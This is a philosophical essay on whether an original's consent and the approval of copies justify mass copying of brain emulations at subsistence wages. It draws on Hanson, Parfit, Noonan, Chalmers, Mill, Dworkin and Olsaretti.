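# Does consent justify mass copying? The original's agreement, the copies' approval, and lives at subsistence

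## The copying economy and the argument from consent

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them, model how each part behaves, and run the whole model on a computer, where it would respond to the world as the scanned person would have. Nobody has made such an emulation, or "em", from a human being. But because software is easy to copy, economists and philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about what would happen to wages, population and ordinary morality if workers were easy to copy too.

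A single willing person could be copied into millions of workers, each earning barely enough to pay for the hardware that runs it. Many people find this prospect appalling. The defence is that the person agreed to be copied and the copies are glad to exist.

### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that behaves as a brain does because it runs the same internal causal processes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A model that need only match the behaviour is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. If the diary model writes "I agree", that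 shows only roughly what the diarist might have written, whereas an emulation's agreement comes from the same processes that would have produced the diarist's own decision.

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the procedure to moving a program onto a new machine. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, so long as she understands the language it is written in. In the same way, engineers who had a good enough model of synapses and cells could reproduce a brain while remaining ignorant of how it thinks. (The paper's word is "upload"; Hanson later switched to "em".)

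Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is likely a few decades away. In September 2026, the release of a wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's nervous system set off a wave of online demos of virtual flies playing video games, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The dispute about mass copying also assumes that emulations would be conscious, since otherwise the copies could not be wronged. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be.

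### Why copying pushes pay down

A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and train, while a copy of an emulation needs no raising or training. As Hanson described it, a machine reads out the state of one emulated brain and writes it into another without disturbing the first. The two minds are identical for an instant, and then their experiences diverge. The copy has the original's skills and can start work at once, so only hardware, law and somebody's willingness to pay limit the number of copies.

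A copy's "original" is the mind, human or emulated, from which it was copied. The "founder" is the human whose scan started the line, and a "clan" is all the copies descended from that founder.

For the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, so income per head has risen. Hanson thinks this depends on how slowly people can have babies. Once factories can turn out workers as fast as machines, an employer or investor can profit by adding workers as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, and each addition pushes the wage down. In a passage from a later book, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan at Econlib, Hanson writes that competition among emulations brings wages to near the full cost of their hardware. Hanson invokes Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. For an emulation, a subsistence wage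 is one that just covers the cost of computing, energy, cooling, communication and space for the machine.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives a looser figure than its slogan of wages "near" subsistence suggests. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. A worker at the top of that range would keep three-quarters of its pay after running costs. A reviewer, in Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), asked whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, took Hanson to be hinting at 50%, and worried that short summaries of the book would lose the difference. Summaries have tended to lose it, though it matters a good deal to anyone who has to live on what remains after running costs.

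### The contract lawyer

Hanson's 1994 paper explains the fall in wages using an imagined emulated contract lawyer. She is indifferent to whether the world should contain more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep everything that cannot be shared, such as her painting, her spouse and her present job, and the copy would start without them.

She might plausibly agree, Hanson says, if she decided that the copy would consider its life "worth living", better to have existed than not. The copy can earn a lawyer's wages. So she asks whether those wages, plus the interest on whatever money the copy starts out with, would cover some minimum standard of living. In symbols, with *w* for the expected wage, *E* for the copy's starting wealth, *i* for the interest rate and *m* for the minimum income she thinks a life needs, she says yes whenever

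*w* + *iE* ≥ *m*.

*E* can be negative. A lender could pay for the copy's new brain and body, and the copy might still find life worth living while paying off the debt. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 40 a year and the copy begins 200 in debt at 5% interest. The copy owes 10 a year in interest, so the original's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she will agree to a copy, is 50. It would be higher if the copy also had to repay the principal. Hanson then drops the assumption that she is neutral. Her reservation wage would be lower if she liked the company of copies and higher if she disliked the competition.

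Suppose contract lawyers earn 500. She says yes. Her copy shares her values and faces the same question, so it says yes too, and so do the copies after that. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers the wage slightly, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches 50.

Other lawyers may find this reasoning repellent and refuse to be copied at any such wage. Their refusal hardly matters, because a few lawyers who accept the reasoning are enough to fill the market, provided that there are too many of them to band together and hold wages up. If one of the few has a threshold of 45, that lawyer's copies will undercut the rest. The wage ends near the lowest that any such lawyer will take. Many of the earlier lawyers have lost their work even though there are more lawyers than ever, and a large share of the profession consists of copies of one person.

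In this story, the wage at which copying stops depends on the lawyer's values and may be well above subsistence. Hanson concedes that few people today whose emulations would be productive would work for subsistence pay. He still expects wages to keep falling, because the people who will accept the lowest pay will be copied most.

The lawyer's question also shifts from whether the copy's life would be worth living to whether the copy would *consider* it worth living. In the sense philosophers usually need, a life is worth living if it contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. The lawyer could predict the copy's opinion perfectly and still not know how well its life was going.

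### What a subsistence wage leaves open

Humans living at subsistence have usually suffered hunger, cold and untreated illness because they couldn't afford enough food, fuel or medicine. An emulation's bills are for computing and cooling, and once those are paid, comfortable virtual surroundings cost little extra. Hanson's book describes workers who are poor and overworked, working perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, but who need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime, and who spend their free time in beautiful places. Bayesian Investor pointed out that, by one measure, they are rich people with high living expenses.

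In another post at Econlib (2016), Caplan asked why the emulations' creators would be so kind. He suggested that an employer might get more work from an emulation by threatening it with exhaustion and pain, and might occasionally carry out the threat to keep it credible. Hanson had argued in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests that it motivates skilled workers poorly. Caplan replied that these employers refrain because a free worker would quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and were motivated well enough by fear of execution.

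Caplan has the better of this exchange, I think most readers will agree, as far as unfree workers go.

Hanson's evidence comes from workers who can leave, so we can learn little from it about those who cannot. Either way, a copy's life could be pleasant or dreadful on the same wage. The contract lawyer asked only about income, but how a copy's life goes depends on its working conditions, its temperament and who has power over it.

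### Forecast and approval

Hanson wrote in 1994 that the wealth of each member of a much-copied line may decline, but that this would "not be a bad thing from their point of view". By agreeing to be copied, he argued, they show that they would rather have many poor copies than one rich one, much as parents choose to have children over the easier life they could have had without them.

Parents pay for their children themselves, which weakens the comparison with the lawyer. She keeps her job, her spouse and her painting, while her copy may start life in debt. Approving copies one at a time also doesn't show that a lawyer favors the resulting total. In a footnote, Hanson requires enough willing lawyers that they cannot conspire to keep wages high, which implies that they might want to. A lawyer who would rather see a thousand prosperous copies than a million poor ones can still approve the next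 copy, because refusing would not keep wages up.

Treating the paper as a manifesto would be unfair, though. After the bioethicist James Hughes called its scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", he and Hanson debated this point by email in 2006. Hanson replied that he had mainly tried to forecast. Economists start from a lightly regulated market because it is the simplest case to analyse, he said, and they do not recommend it by doing so. Likewise, he spends most of *The Age of Em* describing a world before he asks, in the chapter *Choices*, whether it is a good one. Hughes remained sceptical, with some reason, since the 1994 paper does advise governments to accept emulations, or at worst tax them, rather than delay them.

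When Hanson does give a moral reason, it mainly concerns the value of the emulations' lives rather than consent. He told Hughes that creating beings with lives worth living is good, and that policies that raise wages a lot would prevent the vast majority of emulations from existing. He thought this loss must weigh against such policies, though not necessarily decisively. Hughes answered that merely possible people have no rights, so limiting their number does them no injustice. Their disagreement leaves open whether the original's agreement and the copies' approval justify anything by themselves.

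### The argument in steps

Neither man lays the defence from consent out formally. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. The original agrees to the copying, knowing the terms and under no pressure.
2. That agreement counts as the copy's agreement too.
3. The copies, once they exist, approve of having been made.
4. Agreement and approval show that the copying wrongs nobody and that the copies' lives are good.

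Therefore mass copying is justified, even at a subsistence wage.

The contract lawyer is a model for premise 1. Premise 2 is appealing because a copy begins with exactly the original's memories and habits of mind. Support for premise 3 comes from Hanson's claim in *The Age of Em* that to most ems "it seems good to be an em", and from an example in the debate with Hughes. Suppose hardware costs $1 a year for each worker, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100. John Smith, an emulation, needs 10,000 employees. Hiring them legally costs $1,000,000 a year, while running 10,000 hidden copies of himself costs $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. Hanson presumes that John's copies will not complain. He meant the example to show how hard such a law would be to enforce, but it also shows how natural premise 3 can seem.

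Most of the argument's problems are in premise 4. First, "nobody" includes outsiders. The lawyers who lost their livelihoods agreed to nothing, and neither did the human workers whom emulations would displace. Hanson answers that total wealth would rise, so people who own shares and property could end up better off, but he admits that many might fail to spread their assets in time. The argument from consent therefore covers the copies at most.

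### Three jobs for consent

Even for the copies, premise 4 requires consent and approval to do several different things, and they may do one without doing the others.

Consent can give permission for an act, but it does not show that the act will benefit anyone. A patient's agreement turns what would otherwise be an assault into an operation, even if the operation goes badly. Permission must come before the act, from someone entitled to give it.

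Agreement beforehand or approval afterwards can also be evidence of welfare, though such evidence can be wrong. If a lodger renews her lease every year, the room is probably decent. Her renewal is stronger evidence the more likely she would have been to leave a damp room, and if she would renew anywhere, it is no evidence about this room.

A copy's approval might instead make its life good. On some theories of welfare, a life goes well because the person living it endorses it, or because it contains what they want. If such a theory is right and requires only endorsement, a copy's settled gladness is enough to make its life good.

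Bostrom and Shulman's tentative proposals for digital minds, which include emulations and other conscious software, only make sense if these jobs are separate. They propose that no AI capable of informed consent should work without giving it, but add that such consent does not reliably protect a mind's interests, particularly where an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also advise against making a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to have been made. This last proposal implies that a mind can approve of its existence while its life goes badly, so anyone who thinks endorsement alone makes a life good has to reject the proposal or explain it away.

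Premises 1 and 2 are about permission. The approval in premise 3 comes too late to authorise the copying that produced it. It can therefore support premise 4 only by being evidence that the copies' lives are good, or by making them good.

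## What the original agrees to, and whether the copy has agreed too

In Hanson's 1994 example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied and keeps her job, her spouse and her painting. The copy gets none of them, and it is hard to see how the lawyer's agreement makes this the copy's own choice. Premise 2 says that the original's agreement counts as the copy's agreement too. It is most plausible for the more careful way of making copies that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*.

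### The copying procedure

An em with an established place in the world receives an offer from somebody who wants to create another worker like her. She can ask about the new em's job, where it would live and who its friends would be. If she is willing, she opens a display that describes every role that will exist after the copying, usually including her current one, and approves the whole set. Hanson's condition is that an em who starts a copy should be ready and willing to take on any of the roles herself. Each em learns which role it has only after the copying. Usually one carries on in the old role and the others begin new ones.

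Suppose an em is copied to fill ten roles. All ten ems remember reading the list, deciding that they could bear the worst job on it, and saying yes. None of them remembers giving that job to someone else. The em who gets it cannot complain that the others knew more or decided without it, because only one mind existed at the time of the decision. Prior consent can hardly get stronger than this, whereas no child remembers agreeing to be born. *The Age of Em* adds that ems who can veto copies feel a stronger ownership of their existence, though that feeling could be mistaken.

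Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies, which he calls "spurs". A spur begins at the start of the working day, often has a task of about an hour, and retires or ends by the close of the day. An em who approves a typical list of roles must therefore be ready to be the copy that ends. Hanson thinks ems will see this as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. In 1994 he compared the attitude to forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much. The comparison fits the em who carries on the next day better than the spur that ends, because that spur doesn't live past the hours that are forgotten.

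### Who said yes?

A copy's memory of agreeing doesn't prove that the copy agreed. The memory is accurate if the copy is the same person as the original, but if the copy is someone new, it is remembering what another person did. Philosophers have debated a closely related question about personal identity since the 1960s, mostly through thought experiments about brain surgery.

Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, retells the standard case. Surgeons move Brown's brain into another man's skull, and the man who wakes up has Brown's memories and character. Most modern philosophers say that he is Brown. It seems natural to say the same if the surgeons move only half the brain and destroy the rest. But if they move the two halves into different heads, two men wake up with equally good claims to be Brown, who was one man. Philosophers call this fission. Many of them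 hold that a person lasts as long as there is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory and other mental links, and they usually add that the chain must not branch. On that account, Brown ceases to exist when fission happens, and two new people come into existence.

On this view, Brown lives if the surgeons destroy one half and is gone if they save both. Derek Parfit saw that this is a strange guide to what Brown should want, since it would be silly of him to pay for the destruction. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Instead, we have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with us and have a decent life, whether or not they are strictly the same person as us.

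Copying an em is a form of fission that needs no surgery. On Parfit's view, none of the ten ems is strictly the original, although each has the kind of continuity with her that makes a future worth caring about. Strictly, then, nobody who exists after the copying ever agreed to it. But this argument proves too much, because the em who returns to the lawyer's own desk wouldn't have agreed to anything either, and would be free of the lawyer's debts and marriage. Noonan imagines a society in which people can divide whenever they like, and points out that punishing only the person who did wrong would be useless there, because wrongdoers could escape by dividing. People could escape contracts in the same way, so an em society would have to let obligations pass to successors. Hanson suggested a workable rule in a footnote: hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does, and let families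 of copies buy insurance.

The rule may be sensible, but being liable for a debt doesn't mean having agreed to it. A dead man's debts reduce what his heirs inherit, and nobody infers that the heirs agreed to the loan. Premise 2 requires the original to have had the authority to accept a hard life on the copy's behalf, and the practical need for somebody to answer for debts does not give her that authority.

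On one account of fission, the copy did agree. According to the "multiple occupancy" view of David Lewis and others, if Brown is going to divide, two people are already there, sharing one body and one stream of thought, and the operation only separates them. On this view of copying, ten people were present when the lawyer said yes, and each of the ten ems is one of them.

Noonan defends this view, but part of his defence raises a problem for consent. Before the division, none of these people can single himself out in thought. Each can only think "we", which is ambiguous between "all of us" and "some of us". When the lawyer thinks "I could put up with that job", the thought means that some of them could. The person who will get the job did agree, but it could not have refused the job on its own or asked the others for compensation, because any thought it had was also the thought of the other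 nine.

Other philosophers regard the copy as a new person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supposes that he has a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kinds of experience, but if Chalmers is killed, he does not survive as the twin. He then imagines a scan that leaves the brain intact, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and has the rights to Dave's friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is at best a branch-line copy. A "closest-continuer" theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, gives the same result while BioDave exists. If DigiDave is somebody new, then he did not exist when Dave agreed, so nobody could have asked him, and the agreement he remembers giving was Dave's.

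BioDave's case is easier than that of two ems because his biological brain makes him an obvious candidate for the real Dave. An em and its copy run the same software in the same state and differ only in hardware.

Telling a copy "you agreed to this" assumes one side of an open dispute about personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological account of identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter, 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death. The question did not cover copies that exist alongside the original, where survival is harder to defend.

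The claim has consequences beyond consent. Chalmers finds it uncomfortable that, if Dave survives as both beings, DigiDave may have the same rights as BioDave. If continuity with the original is enough to give the copy her agreement, it may also be enough to give the copy a share of the painting. A defender can reply that the original also agreed to the division of property, and that the copy inherited that agreement too. This reply is consistent, but it means that everything in the copy's situation, including what it may not ask for, depends on a decision made before it could speak for itself.

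### Going to sleep

In one blog post, Hanson asks people to study the lives of their strange descendants before disowning them. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the post at length. Readers took up the dispute in the post's comments, where one objected that the original had agreed to be copied, but not to be the copy and start again with nothing. The original could lounge on an island while his copy toiled at a job the original would never have taken.

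Another reader answered that the original had agreed to both. Denying this would be like saying that someone should be painlessly killed tonight because their future self has not agreed to wake up tomorrow. We also know fairly well what the copy wants, because moments ago it was the person who said yes.

The sleep comparison shows that consent doesn't expire just because time passes. A patient who wakes after an operation can't complain that the surgeons consulted only yesterday's patient. But the comparison doesn't fit the island case, because the person who goes to sleep is the one who wakes up with the hangover. On the island, the consequences of the original's agreement fall on someone else.

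The defender also replied that people are free to ruin their health and waste their money, even though their future selves will suffer for it. That is mostly true, but a drinker will have to live with the damage to his own liver. This gives him a reason to stop, which the man on the island lacks, and it is a large part of why the rest of us leave the decision to the drinker.

Hanson's readiness condition requires the islander to be willing to become the drudge. If he believes that he may become the drudge, he will either refuse or bargain for a better job. Whether the original's consent can stand in for the copy's therefore depends more on whether originals meet this condition than on the metaphysics of sleep.

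Even a sincere original might not be able to authorise everything. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggested that one copy's rule over a family of copies could be fair, because the copies chose it before they split. On this view, anyone enslaved by his own copies must be the sort of person who would have enslaved them. Another participant asked whether a copy could appeal to the law if the original had arranged, before duplicating himself, for that copy to be abused and the other to benefit. The copy could not if the earlier consent settles everything. I'd guess that most legal systems would side with the abused copy, because today they don't let anyone sell himself into slavery, even though the seller and the slave are clearly the same person.

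### One "yes", three meanings

Numbers make the readiness condition easier to test. Suppose the lawyer's present post is worth 10 to whoever has it, on a scale where 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. She can approve nine copies, whose posts would each be worth *w*. Which values of *w* would she accept?

She might treat the outcome as a lottery over her own future, with ten equally likely tickets. The average ticket is then worth

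(10 + 9*w*) / 10.

If *w* is 1, a life barely worth living, the average is 1.9. Refusing guarantees her 10, so she refuses. Making more copies doesn't help. If her own post is worth *b* and there are *n* copies, the average is (*b* + *nw*) / (*n* + 1), which reaches *b* only when *w* is at least *b*. On this reading, she agrees only to posts at least as good as the one she has.

She might instead judge as a parent does. In 1994 Hanson wrote that an upload considering a copy is "much like a parent considering making a child". She keeps her 10 whatever happens, and asks whether the new life would be worth living. If she loses nothing by copying, any *w* above 0 is enough.

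Real parents usually want more than that. At Econlib, Caplan mocked Hanson's reassurance that subsistence wages have been the norm for humans and other animals. He asked readers to imagine telling middle-class American parents that their child will earn a subsistence wage, then offering them that reassurance. A threshold of 0 therefore favours the defence, since a lawyer who judged as most parents do would set it higher.

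Or she might not identify with the copies at all. If somebody offers her a fee, her own prospects are 10 plus the fee, whatever the value of *w*. She therefore accepts even *w* = −5, which means nine lives that are each worse than nothing. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* thought it would be easy to recruit egoists who don't identify with their copies, because they would ask for almost no assurances about what happened to the copies, and "you could probably already find many of those today".

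An original who agrees to be copied may see the copies' roles as a lottery she has entered herself, or she may think of the copies as a parent thinks of her children. An employer who sees only the "yes" cannot tell which. The lottery view gives premise 2 its best support, because the original accepted the risk of getting any of the roles, and a copy who draws a bad one can fairly say she remembers accepting it. But a prosperous lawyer who takes this view will refuse subsistence wages, so it does not explain why wages fall. A lawyer who reasons like a parent will accept them, but then only the parent has agreed, not the child. Hanson's 1994 account of falling wages uses a lawyer who knows that she will keep her job, while the procedure in *The Age of Em* requires an em who is ready to lose hers. An argument that takes the wages from the 1994 account and the consent from the later book therefore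 uses "yes" in two different senses.

The conflict shrinks as the originals get poorer. An em whose own post is worth 1 can sincerely treat the outcome as a lottery and accept nine more posts worth 1. Archive copies offer an easier way to get the same answer from someone rich. Hanson suggests that ems might let others store archive copies of them and wake these later to consider offers. A copy that declines might retire or end, as the em agreed when she was stored. The lawyer's stored copy has no post worth 10 to return to. If the alternative is ending, it compares *w* with 0 and accepts a life at 1. An employer who wants a "yes" would do better to ask last year's archive copy than the lawyer. The person and her values are practically unchanged, but the lowest *w* she will accept has fallen from 10 to just above 0. Whether this is agreement "under no pressure", as premise 1 requires, depends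 on what she understood on the day she agreed to storage.

The philosopher Jacob Ross exposed a further defect in averaging with a thought experiment that Noonan discusses. Clive has known nothing but torture. He can continue as one person and suffer ten more years of it, or divide into two people, one of whom will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, with a coin toss deciding which. By averaging, Clive expects 9.5 years if he divides and 10 if he doesn't, so he has a reason to divide, even though dividing only adds a second victim. Noonan answers that, on the multiple occupancy view, if Clive divides, there were two people all along, neither with a life worth living, so there was never a single chooser who could expect 9.5 years.

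Suppose that, on the lawyer's scale, her present post is worth −10 and the nine new ones are worth −5 each. The average across all ten is −5.5, which is better than −10. A miserable em could therefore meet Hanson's condition in full, with her own future at stake in every role, and still agree to create nine lives that are each worse than nothing. Treating the outcome as a lottery protects the copies only when the original's present life is good.

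### Making the readiness real

The condition that an em "should" be ready for any role is an instruction, and a selfish original can ignore it. If the mind on the old hardware always keeps the old post, an original who identifies with whatever runs on her present hardware expects to keep her 10, regardless of what the display describes. Leaving the ems briefly ignorant of their roles after the copying does not change what she expected beforehand.

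A random draw would make the original face the same lottery as her copies, whether or not she cares about them. Every mind, including the one on the old hardware, would have one chance in ten of getting the old post. At *w* = −5, a selfish original's expected outcome would be −3.5. She would agree only for a fee worth at least 13.5 to her if it goes to the mind on her hardware whatever role that mind draws, or 135 if it goes with the old post, which she has only one chance in ten of getting. Little should be lost by drawing at random, because at that moment all ten minds have the same skills, remember the same clients' names and feel the same affection for the spouse. The steps Hanson describes don't require a draw, though.

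The lottery argument fails if the original believes that division will end her. She doesn't expect to become any of the copies, and could agree to be copied for the sake of a payment to someone she loves.

The ems could also be asked again after the copying but before the roles are announced, when ten ems exist and none knows its post. Each could then answer for itself about a job it may be about to start. Theories of identity would no longer matter, because the em that answers is the em that will do the work. The copy would be consenting to its role, though it would be too late to consent to its creation. The worth of this consent would depend on what happens to an em that says no, which raises the problem of withdrawal.

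If the copy is a new person, the original can at best agree on its behalf. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an article from a think tank called the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, starts from medicine, where parents may consent to an experimental treatment for a newborn. The crucial test is whether the person consenting has the patient's best interests in mind, and not chiefly the success of the experiment. An original who judges as a good parent does might pass, but one who accepts *w* = −5 for a fee plainly fails, even though she gave the same answer at the same display. A newborn patient also already exists and needs treatment, while a copy that nobody has made needs nothing. This difference matters in ordinary procreation too.

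### What an em would have to know

To consent to a list of roles, a person must also know what the roles are like. In *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) use a standard that John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed for "digital duplicates", their term for partial imitations of real people, such as chatbots that impersonate the dead. Among other conditions, the person must give informed consent both to the duplicate's creation and to its continuing use. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask what information the person needs, whether consent can be revoked, and whether making a duplicate, like slavery, might be something nobody can truly consent to. Consent to a chatbot protects the person imitated, but an emulation has a life of its own, so the original must also know what that life would be like.

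In a mature em economy, ems could have better information about their futures than any human gets. *The Age of Em* points out that they can get a good picture of those futures by watching older copies of themselves in the same jobs. A human law student can talk to experienced lawyers, but not to a version of herself who has practised law for thirty years.

The display would still leave out anything nobody plans. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who got one copy of an upload could secretly make millions more and force them into slave labour by torture, which need not leave physical evidence. The lawyer agrees only to the nine posts, but each copy she approves is another that somebody could steal. A fair description of the roles would have to include the chance of theft and who is guarding against it.

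A clan's founder has no older copies to watch. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and to be of people at the peak of their careers, so the founder's present life will not be one of the roles available. No one can tell her whether she will survive. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive such an upload, but says he would hesitate before undergoing one.

The founder also has to consider that the emulation might be faulty. Hanson expected that brain models that were not quite good enough, for instance because they got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would mostly go crazy or attempt suicide. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the prospects for whole brain emulation, told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights and yet "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. He asked when we should shut one down, and whether we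 would otherwise store it indefinitely. An emulation that cannot express its wishes can neither confirm the founder's consent nor object to it, so she would have to leave instructions that answer Sandberg's questions in advance, when she can only guess at the emulation's condition.

The likelihood of such failures depends on the engineering. Linssen and Koene's *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* describes a trade-off between how well a model performs and what it costs to collect the data and run the model. So before the founder can consent, she has to know how much detail the engineers will keep, what they will leave out to save money, and which tests the emulation must pass before anyone copies it.

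Somebody has to be the first subject of those tests. The IEET article asks how anyone could find out whether the software works if it is unethical to run the trials, and proposes that a responsible committee consent on behalf of the minds involved. A committee could catch a dishonest recruiter. It could also insist on knowing who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing, a question that Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* says should be answered before the technology matures. But the committee would know no more than the founder about what it is like to be the emulation.

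Her consent still counts for something. The first volunteers for a new drug don't know how it will feel either, and we accept their agreement if the researchers admit what they don't know and will stop when things go wrong. These volunteers accept a risk to themselves, and a founder can knowingly accept the same kind of risk for the first emulation. Her agreement is a poor basis for making the millionth copy, but Hanson's procedure doesn't have to rely on it for that, because a later, better-informed em approves each new set of roles.

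That protection depends on refusals being respected. Hanson noted, without recommending it, that experimenters could rerun their trials on a mind from the same starting point. A recruiter with access to an archive copy could do the same with a job offer. If the copy refuses, he could end it, wake the same archive again and reword the offer, repeating this until a copy agrees. The em that agrees would remember being asked only once, as would every copy made from it, so its consent would not be informed unless it knew how many times he had asked.

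## Whether a copy who may quit is still consenting

Suppose the lawyer's agreement does pass to her copy, so that when the copy remembers accepting a subsistence post, it remembers its own decision. After a year of work, it wants to stop. An employer who answers "you agreed to this" is assuming that last year's decision still binds the copy, even though it has since changed its mind.

English and American courts will make a worker who breaks her contract pay damages, but they generally won't order her back to work. This rule gives less protection to an em that already owes money for the hardware it runs on.

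### Selling oneself

John Stuart Mill thought the state should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for anyone who sells himself into slavery. He argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a man be "free not to be free". His reason was that we respect a man's choices out of regard for his liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all later use of it.

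Anyone who signs a contract gives up some liberty, so this argument needs a limit somewhere between a year's service and a lifetime's. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick set no limit, and wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery.

Mill gave a better reason against irrevocable contracts in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). We trust people to judge their own interests because they have experience of their own lives. We have much less reason to trust their judgment when they settle a distant future in advance and cannot reverse the decision after living with it. The lawyer agreed to the job without ever having done it, whereas the copy has now done it for a year. Ems could learn what a job is like by watching older copies do it, so Mill's reason counts for less against an em's contract than against a human's.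 It still counts, because a job can turn out worse than it looked.

### The earlier self and the later one

In medicine, an earlier decision does sometimes govern a later self, through advance directives that state what treatment people want if they lose the ability to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy every day. He imagined that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment once she became demented, and argued that treating her would violate her autonomy. He distinguished "experiential" interests in pleasure and comfort from "critical" interests in living the sort of life one thinks good. Margo could no longer form a view about her critical interests, so Dworkin thought her last competent view still stood.

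The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that the younger Margo had signed without knowing what dementia would be like for her, and that the older Margo, who had dementia, was enjoying her life. Dresser thought doctors should look after the patient as she is now.

Neither Dworkin nor Dresser helps the employer. Dworkin's argument applies only to people who have lost the ability to reason as they once did. The copy reasons as well as the lawyer did, so he would let its new decision replace the old one. Dresser would favour the copy's present interests whether or not it had kept that ability. They would disagree if a founder had left instructions to shut down a damaged emulation that is cheerful but cannot think about its life as a whole. Dworkin's rule also needs a safeguard if employers can alter minds. Otherwise an employer could dull a copy until it could not reconsider, and then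 enforce the contract it had signed when it was sharper.

Spurs, the copies made for a single short task, are a harder case. Suppose an em agrees at nine that its spur will end at ten, and at ten the spur would rather go on. The spur has learned little about the work in that hour. But when the em agreed, it could still expect to be the one who carried on, and the spur knows that it won't be.

The agreement at nine is a good reason to expect that few spurs will object, but it gives the employer no right to overrule the ones that do. We sometimes hold people to a promise against their present wishes. Ulysses' sailors were right to follow his earlier order and ignore him when he begged to be untied from the mast, because the Sirens' song had distorted his judgement and he would be grateful once the ship was past. But nothing has distorted the spur's judgement, and if its employer holds it to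 the promise it will never be grateful, though the original might be.

### Staying as consent

A defender of mass copying can appeal to the copy's current consent instead of the original's agreement. If the copy is free to quit and keeps coming to work, it consents again each day. This is better consent than the original could give, because it comes from the mind that does the work. It counts only if the copy knows its options, can act on them, and has somewhere acceptable to go.

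Ems may find it harder than we do to know their options. *The Age of Em* describes ems who agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation therefore suspects that it is in a simulation, and Hanson thinks this will make ems especially loyal. A sudden offer of freedom is unusual, so an em that turns it down may be content, or it may think its employer is testing it.

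In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats slavery as a bundle of rights over another person's pain, actions and income. Free workers sell some of these rights for short periods when they take an ordinary job. He says they differ from slaves mainly in how easily they can change jobs, and the harder that is, the more their position resembles a slave's. By this test, a copy that starts life in debt is already partly unfree, because it owes interest whichever employer it works for. Employers in a competitive market also offer much the same pay, so quitting can get a copy away from a cruel manager but won't raise its wage above subsistence.

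The copy might retire instead. Hanson expects slow retirement to be very cheap, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. That also means an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed. At Hanson's typical speed, a thousand times human, a worker lives through a thousand years in each calendar year. Retiring to human speed would cut both its running cost and the amount of life it gets per calendar year by a factor of a thousand. Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two and makes no forecast beyond that, so a retired em could count on only a year or two of leisure, while its working colleagues would live through a thousand years or more. Many tired workers would still choose retirement, and an employer who guaranteed it would have a far stronger claim that those who stayed had consented.

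### When no alternative is acceptable

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti argued that a choice isn't voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. In one of her examples, a woman is free to leave a desert city but stays involuntarily, because she would die on the journey. Another woman is locked in her city by an electric fence but stays voluntarily, because she loves the city and has no wish to leave.

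On Olsaretti's account, whether a copy works voluntarily depends on why it works. A copy that loves contract law and would turn down a rich retirement to practise it works voluntarily, even if its only alternative is deletion, whereas a copy that works to avoid deletion does not. Both do the same work and give the same answer when asked whether they want to stay, so the surest way to tell them apart is to offer each an acceptable way out and see whether they take it.

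Nozick thought that whether a choice is voluntary depends on whether the people who limited the alternatives had a right to act as they did. In his example, twenty-six women and twenty-six men want to marry, and each group agrees on how to rank the other. The most attractive pair marry, then the next, until the last two can marry only each other or nobody. If they marry, they do so voluntarily, according to Nozick, because the other fifty acted within their rights. He says the same of a worker who must take a bad job or starve, so long as everyone else acted within their rights. On this view, a copy can consent to subsistence work even when no employer will pay more and no landlord will host it for free.

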